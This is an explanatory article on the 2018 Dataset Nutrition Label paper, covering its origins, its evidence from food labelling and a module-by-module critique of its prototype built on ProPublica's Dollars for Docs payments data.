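# The Dataset Nutrition Label of 2018: the paper and its first prototype

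## Why the authors proposed a nutrition label for datasets

The Dataset Nutrition Label (the Label) is a standard summary of what a dataset contains, for people to read before they use it to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its name and look come from the Nutrition Facts panel on packaged food in the United States. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) proposed the idea in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* and tried it on one dataset, Dollars for Docs, in which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica had compiled payments by drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals. Their prototype was a web page with seven modules, each reporting one kind of information about the data.

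The Label came out of Assembly, a programme that the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab ran for people from companies, universities and civil society. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, the 2018 round started on 22 January with 21 participants, who spent two weeks on design and team building, took a course on the ethics of AI, and had twelve weeks to develop a project. The Label's five authors had varied backgrounds. Assembly's biographies describe Sarah Holland as a public policy manager at Google, Ahmed Hosny as a data scientist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and Sarah Newman as an artist and researcher at Harvard's metaLAB. Joshua Joseph had worked for years on machine learning in finance. Kasia Chmielinski, then a technologist at the US Digital Service, had been on the founding team of a company that uses algorithms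 to predict credit risk.

In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, a member of the team recalls that the idea came up while the group was snacking on leftover food in the building and worrying about "found data", datasets that anyone can download from the internet with no good way to judge their quality. They began talking about food labels and noticed that they sometimes hesitated over food without one. They wondered whether a label for datasets might in time teach people to expect one, and they spent four months building it.

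The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv as a draft dated May 2018. A revised version became the first chapter of *Data Protection and Privacy: Data Protection and Democracy*, which Hallinan, Leenes and colleagues (2020) edited for Hart Publishing. The book grew out of a conference in Brussels in January 2019, and the organisers' page, CPDP's *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 12* (2019), gives a slightly earlier publication date of 15 December 2019. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), describes how the team rebuilt the Label in 2020 around the intended use of a dataset.

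### Checking the data before the model

Holland and colleagues explain the problem through supervised learning, a common way to build a predictive model. For example, a bank may want a model that predicts whether it should approve a mortgage. A data specialist (the paper's term for anyone who works with data in automated decision systems, from analysts to AI researchers) collects old applications and the bank's decisions on them. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible, and the bank uses the model on new applicants.

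That procedure does not distinguish past answers given for good reasons from those given for bad ones. If loan officers used to turn down creditworthy applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the training data records those refusals as correct answers, and the model learns to repeat them. Gaps in the data also do damage, because a model trained on few examples of some group of people can learn little about them.

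Holland and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who found that word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which software represents words, had absorbed gender stereotypes from ordinary text. The embeddings paired "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". They also cite Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), who found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph did worst on darker-skinned women. Holland and colleagues attribute this bias to data that did not represent the population.

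Holland and colleagues look for such faults in the data, rather than in the finished model, mostly because of timing. Models tend to come under scrutiny only once they are in use. If a model then turns out to favour one race or gender, the specialist has to go back to the development stage, find the cause and redo much of the work. By then the model may have harmed people. Inspecting the data at the outset would avoid some of this. The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" sums up the argument in the Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards*.

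The argument is plausible, but Holland and colleagues do not estimate how much effort an early inspection or a late repair takes, or how often the inspection would have made the repair unnecessary. They claim only that early checks could prevent some of the harm. They are right to be modest, because inspection catches only what is visible in the data. A complete and well-balanced dataset can still end up in a model that someone uses for an unsuitable purpose.

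The team ran an anonymous online survey to find out whether data specialists were already doing these checks. Of those who answered, 47% said they did some form of data analysis before building a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. 59% said they had learned mainly from experience and self-directed study, such as online tutorials, blogs, academic papers, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and data competitions.

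These figures are weak evidence. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had limited reach and leaned towards American and European respondents in the private sector, and they recommend a more rigorous one. They do not say in the text or captions how many people took part, so a reader cannot tell whether 74% means 37 people out of 50 or 740 out of 1,000. They also conclude that there is "widespread interest" in better practice, but the three percentages they report measure habits, training and employers' rules, not interest. Their revised chapter has the same percentages and much the same conclusion. The survey suggests only that, among these respondents, whether anyone checked the data depended largely on the person rather than the organisation.

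### The evidence from food labels

A label is a natural remedy to try if the problem is a missing habit, since the food label is a famous attempt to create a habit. Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act in 1990, and the standard panel it required on most packaged food came into use in 1994. Shoppers could then compare two products in the same terms as they chose. Holland and colleagues want people choosing between datasets to be able to do the same.

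Holland and colleagues base their case for the food label largely on surveys of shoppers. More than 80% of consumers told the International Food Information Council (IFIC) that they looked at the label when deciding what to buy or eat, and only 4% said they never used it. The paper takes these figures from a summary of consumer research by Borra (2006), in *Consumer Perspectives on Food Labels*. A Food Marketing Institute survey is stronger evidence because it concerns a decision. It found that about a third of consumers had stopped buying some food because of what they read on its label. The paper places that survey five years after the mandate, counting from the Act, but the survey dates from 1995, when the panel itself had been in use for about a year.

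In later surveys, most Americans say they read the label. In IFIC's *Americans’ Perceptions of Nutrition Labels* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults with funding from a food-industry association, 79% said they checked nutrition information on packages at least sometimes, but only 21% said they always did. Government data also show 79% for 2017 to early 2020, but a lower share around the time of Borra's summary. Restrepo, in *Who Regularly Uses the Nutrition Facts Label?* (2025), puts regular use, which includes "sometimes", at 62% in 2005–06.

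All of this is self-reported, and reading a label does not necessarily change what someone eats. Restrepo did find that regular label users took in 191 fewer calories a day than other adults. He controlled for demographic, economic and geographic differences, but his method cannot rule out that people who care about their health both read labels and eat less.

Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, pooled 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. People who saw calorie labels chose slightly fewer calories, about 11 kilocalories less in a 600-kilocalorie meal, or 1.8%. They rated the evidence for this effect as high in certainty. Most of the studies concerned menus in restaurants and cafeterias, so they bear only indirectly on the panel on a cereal box, but they suggest how much a calorie count alone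 can affect people's choices when they see it while choosing food.

Even that small effect is hard to detect when a whole country adopts the labels. Large food businesses in England have had to print calories on their menus since April 2022. In *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that people bought fewer calories as a result. But their estimate is imprecise, ranging from a fall of 471 kilocalories per person per week to a rise of 280, against an average of about 2,350 before the law. A 1.8% cut would be about 42 kilocalories, too small to detect reliably with an estimate that imprecise.

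The evidence on food manufacturers is more favorable to the analogy. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*, which covers 60 studies from 11 countries, labeling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%, a larger figure than Clarke's. Manufacturers also cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%, although those two results rest on only three and four studies. A company that must print an embarrassing number has a reason to change the recipe, even if few shoppers read it. Similarly, a dataset publisher might collect better data because the label will reveal any gaps. Holland and colleagues hope for this effect when they write that the Label will create "an expectation of explanation" among those who publish data. They also note that research on food labels had looked mainly at consumers and less at industry.

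Unlike food companies, dataset publishers had no legal obligation to label their products, so a publisher with embarrassing data could decline. This is one reason Holland and colleagues turn to privacy, where people had tried labels without a legal mandate. Kelley and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, designed a "Privacy Nutrition Label" that sets out in a standard format what a company does with personal data, and tested it on users against other ways of presenting the same policies. As Holland and colleagues report the results, people with the label found information faster and more accurately, understood it better and enjoyed the reading more. These results are good evidence for the format, but they don't show whether anyone went on to refuse a bad policy or whether companies would adopt such a label unprompted.

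Food labels also offered a caution, because many readers could not use the percentages on them. Most nutrients are listed with a percentage of the "Daily Value", a reference amount for one day's diet, which is meant to give the raw number some meaning. Holland and colleagues cite consumers' confusion over this comparison. *The Calcium Quandary* (Block and Peracchio, 2006) reports three studies in which participants struggled to work out from the percentage how much calcium they needed. One of the studies involved people aged 55 and over who were at risk of osteoporosis and so had good reason to want the answer. Holland and colleagues conclude that readers need to know where a reference value comes from and how far to trust it. This applies to their own design, since one module of the Label compares a dataset with US Census figures.

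### Other proposals of 2018, and the Label's goals

Other researchers had identified the same problem at almost the same time. In March 2018 Gebru and colleagues, from Microsoft Research, Georgia Tech, the University of Maryland and the AI Now Institute, released *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where components routinely come with a datasheet. They proposed that a dataset's creators write a document for prospective users covering where the data came from, its main characteristics, the regulations that apply to it, its likely biases and its recommended uses. The 2018 version extended the idea to pretrained models and to commercial services that give programmers access to a model.

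Holland and colleagues cite Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for NLP*, which was then forthcoming. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. A data statement describes in prose the people whose language a dataset contains. With this information, developers can notice before release that a system trained on one population's language is about to be used by another. It can also help researchers trace a bias that has already surfaced, or judge how far an experimental result will generalise. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to be required in system documentation and academic papers in the field.

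Datasheets and data statements are written by people who know the data, and only the people who gathered the data know how they did it and what they left out. But the reader then depends on those people's candour and willingness to do the work. Holland and colleagues call their approach "different, yet complementary". Parts of the Label are also written descriptions, but software computes other parts directly from the data, so some of what a reader sees does not depend on what the publisher thought worth mentioning. They don't assign the job of making a Label to anyone in particular, so either the publisher or an outsider with access to the file could do it. When the data are public, this means a Label can be made even if the publisher is unwilling. The paper lists who will make and maintain Labels in practice among its unanswered questions.

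Holland and colleagues say they wanted to improve how data specialists choose and question datasets, and to prompt them to think critically about what they find. Specialists are therefore the main audience, and the public, including people whom a model will eventually be used to assess, comes second. The team also wanted a tool that people would use, so they favoured efficiency and flexibility over completeness and built the Label from separate modules that anyone could combine to suit a given dataset.

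Holland and colleagues' remaining goal, and their most ambitious, was to find anomalies and unexpected relationships in the data using probabilistic computing, in which software fits a statistical model to a table and uses it to answer queries. They were especially interested in proxies, variables that stand in for others. If a developer deletes the column for race but leaves in the zip code, a model can still recover much of the deleted information where neighbourhoods are segregated. Someone who reads a list of column names may well miss this.

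## How the label is built, and what its five simpler modules show

People often exchange tabular data as CSV files, in which commas separate the values on each line. Almost any program can open a CSV file, but the format has no standard place for facts a reader needs, such as what each column means or who may use the data. In 2015 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, recommended a way to attach these facts, but Holland and colleagues note that data specialists had not widely adopted it. They count a standard format for metadata (facts about a dataset as a whole) as the Label's first contribution.

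They also wanted to save specialists some routine work. Someone who has just obtained a dataset usually starts by plotting histograms and computing basic statistics to see what it contains. A Label would provide those results along with the data.

The team considered only tabular datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, so that they could analyse a narrow range in more depth. According to the paper, the reader's web browser can draw the histograms and calculate simple correlations for datasets of fewer than 100,000 rows, but heavier analyses need a server.

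### Seven modules, a maker and a viewer

Every Label must include the Metadata module. The other six are optional, and which ones to include depends on the kind of data, the effort available and any need for privacy. Holland and colleagues also considered modules they did not build, including one for readers' comments, one for sensitive information and consent, and one to track who had used the data.

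They envisioned two web applications. In the label maker, a user supplies a dataset and picks modules. The software fills in as many fields as it can and alerts the user to those that need human input. It then stores the result in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read. The label viewer turns the JSON file into a page that follows the design rules of the food label, including its typeface and black print on white. Because the content and the design are separate, the team could change the design without remaking every Label, and they expected to do so after user testing.

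They also imagined a central repository of Labels that people could search without needing access to the data. Their sample query is for a facial recognition dataset with more than 100,000 samples. The prototype could not handle images or nearly that many records.

Holland and colleagues rate the modules on five characteristics. "Data exposure" means how much of the underlying data a module reveals.

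| Module | Manual effort | Expertise needed | Data exposure | Subjectivity | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Provenance | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Variables | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Statistics | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Pair Plots | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Medium | High | High | High | Low |
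| Ground Truth Correlations | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Low |

These ratings are the team's own judgements, and they give no rule for assigning them. They write that many of the modules are interactive, but in the table only Pair Plots is rated high for interactivity, and the other six are rated low. Holland and colleagues repeat both the sentence and the ratings in the revised chapter.

The column for manual effort shows which parts of the Label will be hard to produce. Software can generate Statistics and Pair Plots from the file alone, but a person has to write most of Metadata, Provenance and Variables. The only compulsory module is therefore among the most laborious. Labelling a dataset without its publisher's help would be harder for an outsider, who would have to find the licence, the dates and the meaning of each column elsewhere.

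### The test data

The payments in Dollars for Docs come from Open Payments, a federal disclosure programme created by the Affordable Care Act and run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Drug and device companies must report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, travel and research grants. CMS cautions in *Open Payments Public Use Files* (2026) that a payment does not necessarily indicate an improper relationship.

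The companies' reports contained errors, and ProPublica spent several months finding and fixing those in the first release. Some companies had misspelled the names of their own drugs, used several names for one product or listed devices as drugs. ProPublica standardised the names where it could. The release that the Label's team used covered nearly $6.25 billion in payments to more than 800,000 physicians, according to ProPublica's *Dollars for Docs Data*.

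Holland and colleagues chose ProPublica's Dollars for Docs database because it contained information about people and because ProPublica wanted to understand it better. ProPublica gave them access and could answer their questions, so they could try modules that require full knowledge of the data. This was sensible for a first prototype, but it also made the test easy. The team was originally worried about "found data" of unknown quality, whereas ProPublica had already cleaned this database and was willing to help.

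### Metadata, Provenance and Variables

The Metadata module lists the dataset as a CSV file with 500 rows and 18 columns, covering August 2013 to December 2015, with 5.2% of its cells missing. It also gives a filename, a web address, keywords, a release date of January 2017 and a one-paragraph description.

Some of this is too brief to act on. The licence field contains only "cc", presumably for Creative Commons, a family of licences, some of which forbid commercial use or altered versions. ProPublica was selling the full dataset as a "premium version" at the time, so a company that wanted to train a model on it would need to know which terms applied.

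The Provenance module gives only a name, a web address and an email address for the dataset's source, CMS, and its author, ProPublica. Holland and colleagues list version history as part of Provenance when they describe the modules, but the prototype shows none, and elsewhere in the paper they describe version history and change logs as a possible extension. The only trace of a version is in the filename, which begins "201612v1".

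The omission matters for these data because they keep changing. CMS publishes Open Payments twice a year, and each time it may add, correct or remove records from earlier years. On its page for a later release, *Dollars for Docs Data (2013-2016)*, ProPublica warns buyers that the file leaves out any update after January 2018. Two people who downloaded the same dataset a year apart could get different totals, and the prototype would not help them find out why.

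The Provenance module also leaves out the companies that write the records and names only CMS, which publishes them. Doctors and hospitals may check and dispute the entries about themselves before publication, but they do not have to. A reader who sees only "U.S. Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services" might reasonably take the figures for the government's own, when they are what each company reported about itself. The module does not name the person who made the Label either, although Holland and colleagues acknowledge that including the name might be useful.

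The Variables module is more helpful. It describes all 18 columns, mostly in wording that closely matches CMS's data dictionary, and some of the descriptions would prevent mistakes. For example, the date of payment is the date of a single payment or, for a series, the date of the first one. The module also covers ProPublica's additions. ProPublica merged different strengths of a drug under one product name and kept the company's original wording in a separate column.

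A list of columns doesn't show which columns are missing, though. CMS's records for those years include the doctor's specialty and the nature of each payment, such as a consulting fee, but the prototype's table has neither. Without them, a modeller cannot tell a modest lunch from a small speaking fee, or a cardiologist from a dentist. The table also has no zip code, although another module compares payments with Census figures by zip code.

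### Statistics

The Statistics module sorts the columns into four types and summarises each one. Nominal variables are names with no order, such as states. Ordinal variables have an order, such as years. Continuous variables can take any value in a range, and discrete ones are counts.

The module wrongly classifies the manufacturer's ID number as ordinal, though it classifies the physician's as nominal. Both numbers are arbitrary labels, and a company with a higher number does not have more of anything. Someone who relied on the classification might feed the manufacturer's number into a model as if it were a quantity.

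For names, the module reports the most and least frequent entries. Xarelto, a blood thinner, accounts for 200 of the 500 product names, while Aciphex, a drug for acid reflux, appears once. Holland and colleagues use this example to show how quickly a reader can spot an imbalance. That is useful because a model trained on these rows would have many examples of how Xarelto's maker pays doctors, but could learn next to nothing about Aciphex.

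Payments are even more lopsided than products:

| Payment amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.14 |
| Median | 14.00 |
| Mean | 134.21 |
| Standard deviation | 501.99 |
| Maximum | 5,000 |

The median is the middle value, so half the recorded payments were $14 or less. The mean, $134.21, is more than nine times as large because a few big payments pull it up. The smaller half of the payments averages at most $14, so it accounts for at most about 5% of the money.

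This affects the choice of model. Many standard methods, including ordinary linear regression, penalise the square of each error. A model that guessed the mean for every payment would miss a $14 payment by about $120 and the $5,000 payment by about $4,866. After squaring, the second error counts roughly 1,600 times as much as the first, so a handful of unusual rows would strongly influence the fit. A modeller could instead predict the median, or the logarithm of the payment, which shrinks the gap between small and large amounts. Deleting the large payments as outliers would be a mistake if the question is where the money goes.

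The amount is also missing in 47 rows, or 9.4%, nearly twice the overall rate of 5.2% in the Metadata module. This is the column a modeller is most likely to want to predict. The figures do not show whether the gaps are random or concentrated in certain companies or states, which would be worse.

### Checking one module against another

Comparing the modules shows that the label's dates and statistics cover different data. The date range in Metadata, August 2013 to December 2015, describes ProPublica's full database, as do the years 2013–2015 on the prototype's opening page, *Dataset Nutrition Label*. The row count and the statistics describe a subset of 500 rows. In the Statistics module, the programme year is 2014 in 495 of those rows and missing in the other five, so the file is unsuitable for studying how payments changed from year to year.

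Other columns have the same problem. The column that marks whether a product is a drug is "true" in 492 rows and blank in the other eight, so the subset contains no product marked as a medical device. One of the hospital ID columns has a zero, evidently a placeholder, in 481 rows and is blank in the other 19, so it identifies no teaching hospitals. ProPublica's database covers a whole industry's payments to doctors and hospitals, but the subset covers only four manufacturers' payments, made almost entirely to doctors and to promote drugs, in what looks like a single year.

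To its credit, the prototype gives readers enough information to work all of this out, but they have to do the arithmetic themselves, and the Metadata module is misleading. A line saying that the figures came from a subset and explaining how the team drew it would have prevented the confusion. Holland and colleagues refer to "a 500 row dataset subset" but don't explain how they selected it, even in the revised chapter. The 40% share for Xarelto may therefore reflect the industry, those four companies, or only the way the rows were picked.

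The missing values are puzzling too. ProPublica assigned every combination of payment and product a unique ID for its own use, yet 13 of the 500 rows have none. Software normally fills in such a column automatically, so the gaps suggest that the file was altered after ProPublica created the IDs. The product names also suggest a later change. Xarelto appears 200 times in the standardised column but 212 times in the column of original names, which has no gaps. Standardising names should merge variants, so the count should rise or stay the same. The likeliest explanation is that 12 of the 16 blank product names were Xarelto and were somehow lost. Holland and colleagues do not discuss this. The team may have blanked some cells so that the Label would have missing values to display, but that is a guess.

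The most serious pitfall is in the dollar amounts. A company can attribute one payment to as many as five products, and ProPublica's version gives each product its own row. The description in the Metadata module covers the separate rows but not the amount entered in each. ProPublica explains in its notes on method that it applied the full amount to every drug, because the companies had not reported how to divide it, and that this "may result in higher tallies".

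If a company spends $100 on a dinner that promotes three drugs, the file has three rows of $100, and anyone who adds up the column gets $300. The Variables module makes this error more likely because it uses CMS's definition of the amount, which is the value of the payment. That definition was accurate in the government's file, where each row was a payment, but in this file each row is a payment paired with a product.

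ProPublica's choice was reasonable. Leaving out payments that each covered several drugs would have badly distorted the totals of companies that routinely report that way, and any division of a payment among the drugs would have been a guess. On the page for its later release, ProPublica recommends using the file to count the payments linked to a product or to find out who received them, and the repetition doesn't affect either use.

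Counting each transaction number once avoids double counting when adding up total spending. No recorded transaction number appears twice in the 500-row subset, although 34 are missing, so the subset contains little or no double counting of whole payments. Totals for a particular drug can still be too high, because a row for Xarelto may include the full cost of a dinner that also promoted something else. Only 267 of the 500 rows are marked as coming from a payment for a single product.

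### Pair Plots

In the Pair Plots module, the reader picks two columns from drop-down menus and sees how they vary together in histograms or a heatmap (a grid in which colour represents value). Eighteen columns make 153 possible pairs, so the module is most useful to someone who already has a question about the data.

Holland and colleagues give the example of a specialist building a model to predict marketing spending in each state. The specialist plots the recipient's state against the payment amount and finds that California and New York are "more highly correlated with spend". The wording is loose, because a linear correlation needs two quantities and a state's name isn't one. The phrase presumably means that more money went to those states.

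The natural explanation is that more people live there. The 2010 Census counted about 37 million people in California and about 564,000 in Wyoming, so if companies spent the same amount per resident everywhere, California's total would be about 66 times Wyoming's. A model trained on raw totals would mostly learn which states have the most people. Holland and colleagues therefore expect the specialist to adjust for population after consulting the Label, then look for states where spending is unusual. Dividing by the number of doctors might be better still, since doctors receive the payments.

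Even the corrected figures would need to be read with caution. If the 500 rows were spread evenly, each state would have ten, and ten payments of the median size total $140. A single payment of $5,000 would then make a state look like a centre of drug marketing. The word "marketing" is also too broad for these data, because Open Payments leaves out the cost of sales representatives, free samples and advertising, as ProPublica points out.

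Pair Plots can compare only columns that are in the file. None of the 18 columns records anyone's race or income, so the plots cannot show directly whether payments vary with either.

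## What the two inferential modules show about drugs, states and race

The five simpler modules describe the rows and columns of a file, and the other two draw inferences from them. The Probabilistic Model module estimates where a drug's payments tend to go, even if the file has few payments for that drug. The Ground Truth Correlations module looks for links between payments and the race of the people who live where the money went. The team relied on these two modules for its most ambitious goal, finding anomalies and proxies.

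### How BayesDB models a table

The Probabilistic Model module runs on BayesDB, open-source software from MIT that fits a probability model to a table and uses it to answer questions. An ordinary database can only look up and count the rows it has. *BayesDB* (Mansinghka, Tibbetts and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a table of 1,000 satellites. The question is which country probably launched an unknown satellite, and for what purpose, if it is in geosynchronous orbit and weighs 500 kilograms without fuel. A search for satellites in that orbit between 400 and 600 kilograms found only two, both Indian. Widening the range to 300–700 kilograms found 14, none listed as American. BayesDB instead generated 1,000 imaginary satellites that fitted the description. About a quarter were American communications satellites, the most common kind.

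The model's answer may well be better, because the search skips every satellite whose mass is missing from the table, while the model can still learn from the other columns in those rows. But Mansinghka and colleagues don't test that answer, so readers have to trust the model.

The model is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of values a row could have. Estimating those probabilities by counting rows quickly becomes impractical as columns are added. The prototype has only 500 rows, but its 15 products and 40 states or territories alone make 600 combinations.

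BayesDB avoids this by dividing the table. Its default model is closely related to CrossCat, a method for large tables with many kinds of data (Mansinghka, Shafto and colleagues 2015, *CrossCat*). BayesDB sorts the columns into groups and assumes that columns in different groups are unrelated. Within each group, it sorts the rows into clusters with similar values. Within each cluster, it gives each column its own simple distribution, such as a percentage for each state or a bell curve for amounts, so any link between a drug and a state comes from the clusters.

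The user doesn't have to choose the number of groups or clusters. The software starts from random arrangements and revises them repeatedly to fit the data. Several arrangements may fit about equally well, so the software keeps a collection of models and averages their answers. For the satellites, Mansinghka and colleagues used 16 models and about four minutes of computing.

The prototype's question is what share of a drug's payments goes to each state:

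P(state | drug) = P(state and drug) / P(drug)

If BayesDB has put the two columns in the same group, each of its models answers by adding up over the clusters:

P(state | drug) = Σ P(cluster | drug) × P(state | cluster)

This lets the model use rows for other drugs when a drug has few of its own. In an invented example, New Jersey accounts for 10% of the payments in one cluster and 2% in another. A drug has only two payments, and the model gives a payment for that drug a 75% chance of belonging to the first cluster and a 25% chance of belonging to the second. The estimate for New Jersey is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02, or 8%. Counting only the drug's own two rows could give only 0%, 50% or 100%.

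The 8% is more believable than any of those, but it depends on the rare drug behaving like the other drugs in its clusters. If the drug's maker concentrates on a few unusual states, the estimate will be wrong, and two rows are unlikely to reveal the error.

BayesDB can also group columns incorrectly. When Mansinghka and colleagues ran it on a salary survey, the first analysis found no relationship between location and pay. Experts thought this implausible because living costs and competition for staff vary by place, so the team told the software to treat pay as dependent on state. This also changed other relationships in the model, including the apparent effect of job title. A Label that relied on the default settings could similarly report no connection between a drug's payments and geography where one exists.

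### Eliquis, Xarelto and New Jersey

Holland and colleagues describe choosing an underrepresented drug and inferring the probability that it receives a payment in different states. Their figure shows a hypothetical distribution across states for Eliquis, a blood thinner. They report that mostly the same few states lead from drug to drug, with some exceptions. The exception they name is New Jersey, which is likely to receive much more money for marketing Xarelto.

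Xarelto is an odd drug to single out. It is the most common product in the subset, with 200 of the 500 rows, so it hardly needs a model to compensate for a shortage of data. The team could have counted how many of those 200 payments went to New Jersey and shown the count next to the model's estimate. Eliquis may be a better example of a rare drug, but the Statistics module lists only the most and least frequent products, so the number of Eliquis rows is unclear.

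Even 200 rows leave much uncertainty about each state's share when they are spread over as many as 40 states. If ten of them came from New Jersey, its share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. That interval assumes the rows are a random sample, which is doubtful because Holland and colleagues don't explain how they chose the subset. They also report no range of uncertainty for either drug and give no number for "much more".

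Holland and colleagues also move from the probability of a payment to the amount of money. P(state | drug) gives a state's share of the payments, which can be very different from its share of the dollars when amounts are this uneven. Estimating the money would also require the average payment for each combination of state and drug. BayesDB could supply this, but they don't say whether they used it to do so.

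Large states will usually lead such a ranking because they have more doctors. Dividing P(state | drug) by P(state), the state's share of payments for all drugs, would be more informative. A ratio of 3 for New Jersey would mean that its share of Xarelto payments was three times its share of all payments. Holland and colleagues intend the finding only as a flag and expect specialists to look for the reason. One possible reason is that Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary sells Xarelto in the United States, has its headquarters in New Jersey.

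The module's output is synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from the fitted model. They can make the model's implications easier to see, but they add no evidence about the world. Aciphex, for example, has one row in the subset. If BayesDB simulated 10,000 Aciphex payments, the percentages for each state would barely change from one run to the next, but they would still rest on one real payment, the payments for other drugs and the model's assumptions. Adding the simulated rows to a training set would pass those assumptions to the next model as if they were observations.

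Holland and colleagues overstate the value of synthetic data when they write that it lets specialists "address incomplete data". BayesDB can fill a gap with a plausible value, but Mansinghka and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the "simplistic assumption" that data are missing at random. The payment amount is blank in 9.4% of the subset's rows. If those blanks were mostly large payments, BayesDB would fill them with amounts that were too small.

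Holland and colleagues also see synthetic data as a possible way to use sensitive data without revealing them, but they rate this module high for data exposure. That rating seems right, because a model has to reproduce the patterns in a table to be useful. If a pattern comes from one or two people, reproducing it may reveal who they are.

BayesDB has tools that would have made the module more trustworthy. A user can compare simulated rows with real ones to see whether the model fits. The 200 Xarelto rows would have been ideal for this, because a model that got their distribution across states badly wrong would not deserve much trust on rarer drugs. A user can also set a confidence level, and the software leaves a missing value blank if it cannot predict it that confidently. Holland and colleagues report no check of fit in either the paper or the revised chapter.

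The software can also find anomalies, which was one of the team's aims. Mansinghka and colleagues used it to list the geosynchronous satellites with the least probable recorded orbital periods. These satellites take about 1,440 minutes to circle the Earth, but two were recorded at 23.94 minutes, evidently because the period was entered in hours, and one at 142.08, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A histogram of orbital periods would not have revealed the 142.08 as an error, because satellites in lower orbits do take about two hours. The same query on the payments data might find a $5,000 entry for a drug whose other payments are all small. That would have suited the Label better than the ranking of states, because a reader could check the suspicious row against the original record.

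*GenSQL* (Huot, Ghavami and colleagues, 2024), which Mansinghka co-wrote, describes a newer system that adds similar queries to the standard database language SQL. The system accepts CrossCat models and can run in a web browser.

### Comparing payments with the Census

The Ground Truth Correlations module adds data on race, which the payments file lacks. The team used the 2010 US Census as its ground truth, meaning a dataset it treated as accurate, and matched it to the payments by zip code. The module adds up the payments in each zip code and calculates how closely the totals vary with the racial make-up of the population.

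It measures this with the Pearson correlation. If x is the white share of the population in a zip code and y is the total of its payments, the formula is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the zip codes. A zip code raises r if it is above average on both measures or below average on both, and lowers r if it is above average on one and below on the other. r lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly −1 or 1 only if all the points fall on a sloping straight line.

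Five invented areas show how much depends on what y is:

| Area | White share | Total payments | Population | Payments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $3,000 | 1,000 | $3 |
| B | 40% | $1,000 | 500 | $2 |
| C | 60% | $2,000 | 1,000 | $2 |
| D | 80% | $5,000 | 5,000 | $1 |
| E | 100% | $4,000 | 4,000 | $1 |

The average white share is 60% and the average total is $3,000. With payments in thousands of dollars, the top of the fraction is 120 and the bottom is √(4,000 × 10), or 200, so r is 0.6. For payments per person, the top is −100 and the bottom is √(4,000 × 2.8), or about 106, so r is −0.94. The whiter areas receive more money in total only because more people live there. Someone who saw only the first correlation would conclude that the money favoured white areas, but the second suggests the opposite.

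With only five areas, the 0.6 is also unreliable. There are 120 ways to assign the five totals to the five areas, and 42 of them give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. One extra payment of $5,000 in area A, equal to the largest payment in the prototype's subset, would change the 0.6 to −0.23. There are far more real zip codes, but payments are so skewed that a few large ones could still strongly affect the correlation.

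Holland and colleagues report that, in the real data, payments have a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. They add that spending per person shows similar overall trends. They give no coefficients in the text or captions, and they report neither significance tests nor the number of zip codes.

The meaning of a "slight" correlation depends on its size and on the number of zip codes. If r were 0.1, a straight line based on white share would account for only 1% of the variation in payments. With 100 zip codes, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. With 1,000, chance would be a less likely explanation, although neighbouring zip codes tend to be similar and so provide less evidence than their number implies. Holland and colleagues call relationships like these "anomalous" and advise specialists to watch for them in training,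 but a slight correlation of unknown size is weak support for that advice.

The comparison per person is reassuring only if it corrects for population, as in the invented example. Holland and colleagues don't specify whether the persons in the prototype's "spend_per_person" measure are residents or the doctors who received the money. Their illustrations are also confusing, because one highlights negative correlations between total payments and demographics, while the other highlights positive correlations for spending per person. The two may show different demographic groups, but this isn't clear from the captions.

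The source of the zip codes is also unclear, since the only location in the file is the recipient's state. The team may have taken them from the original government records, but neither the paper nor the revised chapter describes this step. Hosny's GitHub page lists a public repository of prototypes for the Label, which may contain the code that joined the tables.

The missing step matters because a join can fail unnoticed. A zip code stored as a number loses its leading zero, so 02139 in Massachusetts becomes 2139 and matches nothing. The correlation could also easily change depending on whether zip codes with no payments are counted as zeros or left out. If they are counted, it reflects whether white areas are more likely to get any money as well as how much they get, while leaving them out limits it to the amounts in places that got some.

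### What the correlations leave out

A correlation between areas need not hold for the people in them, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The risk is serious here because the Census and the payment data cover different people. The Census gives the race of a zip code's residents. The state column in Dollars for Docs refers to a recipient's business address, and a zip code from the same address would show where a doctor works. A hospital in a mostly white suburb might employ mostly Asian and Black doctors, who could receive every payment in that zip code. The module would still count those payments towards a correlation between payments and white population. It also doesn't measure the race of the doctors' patients, who may live elsewhere.

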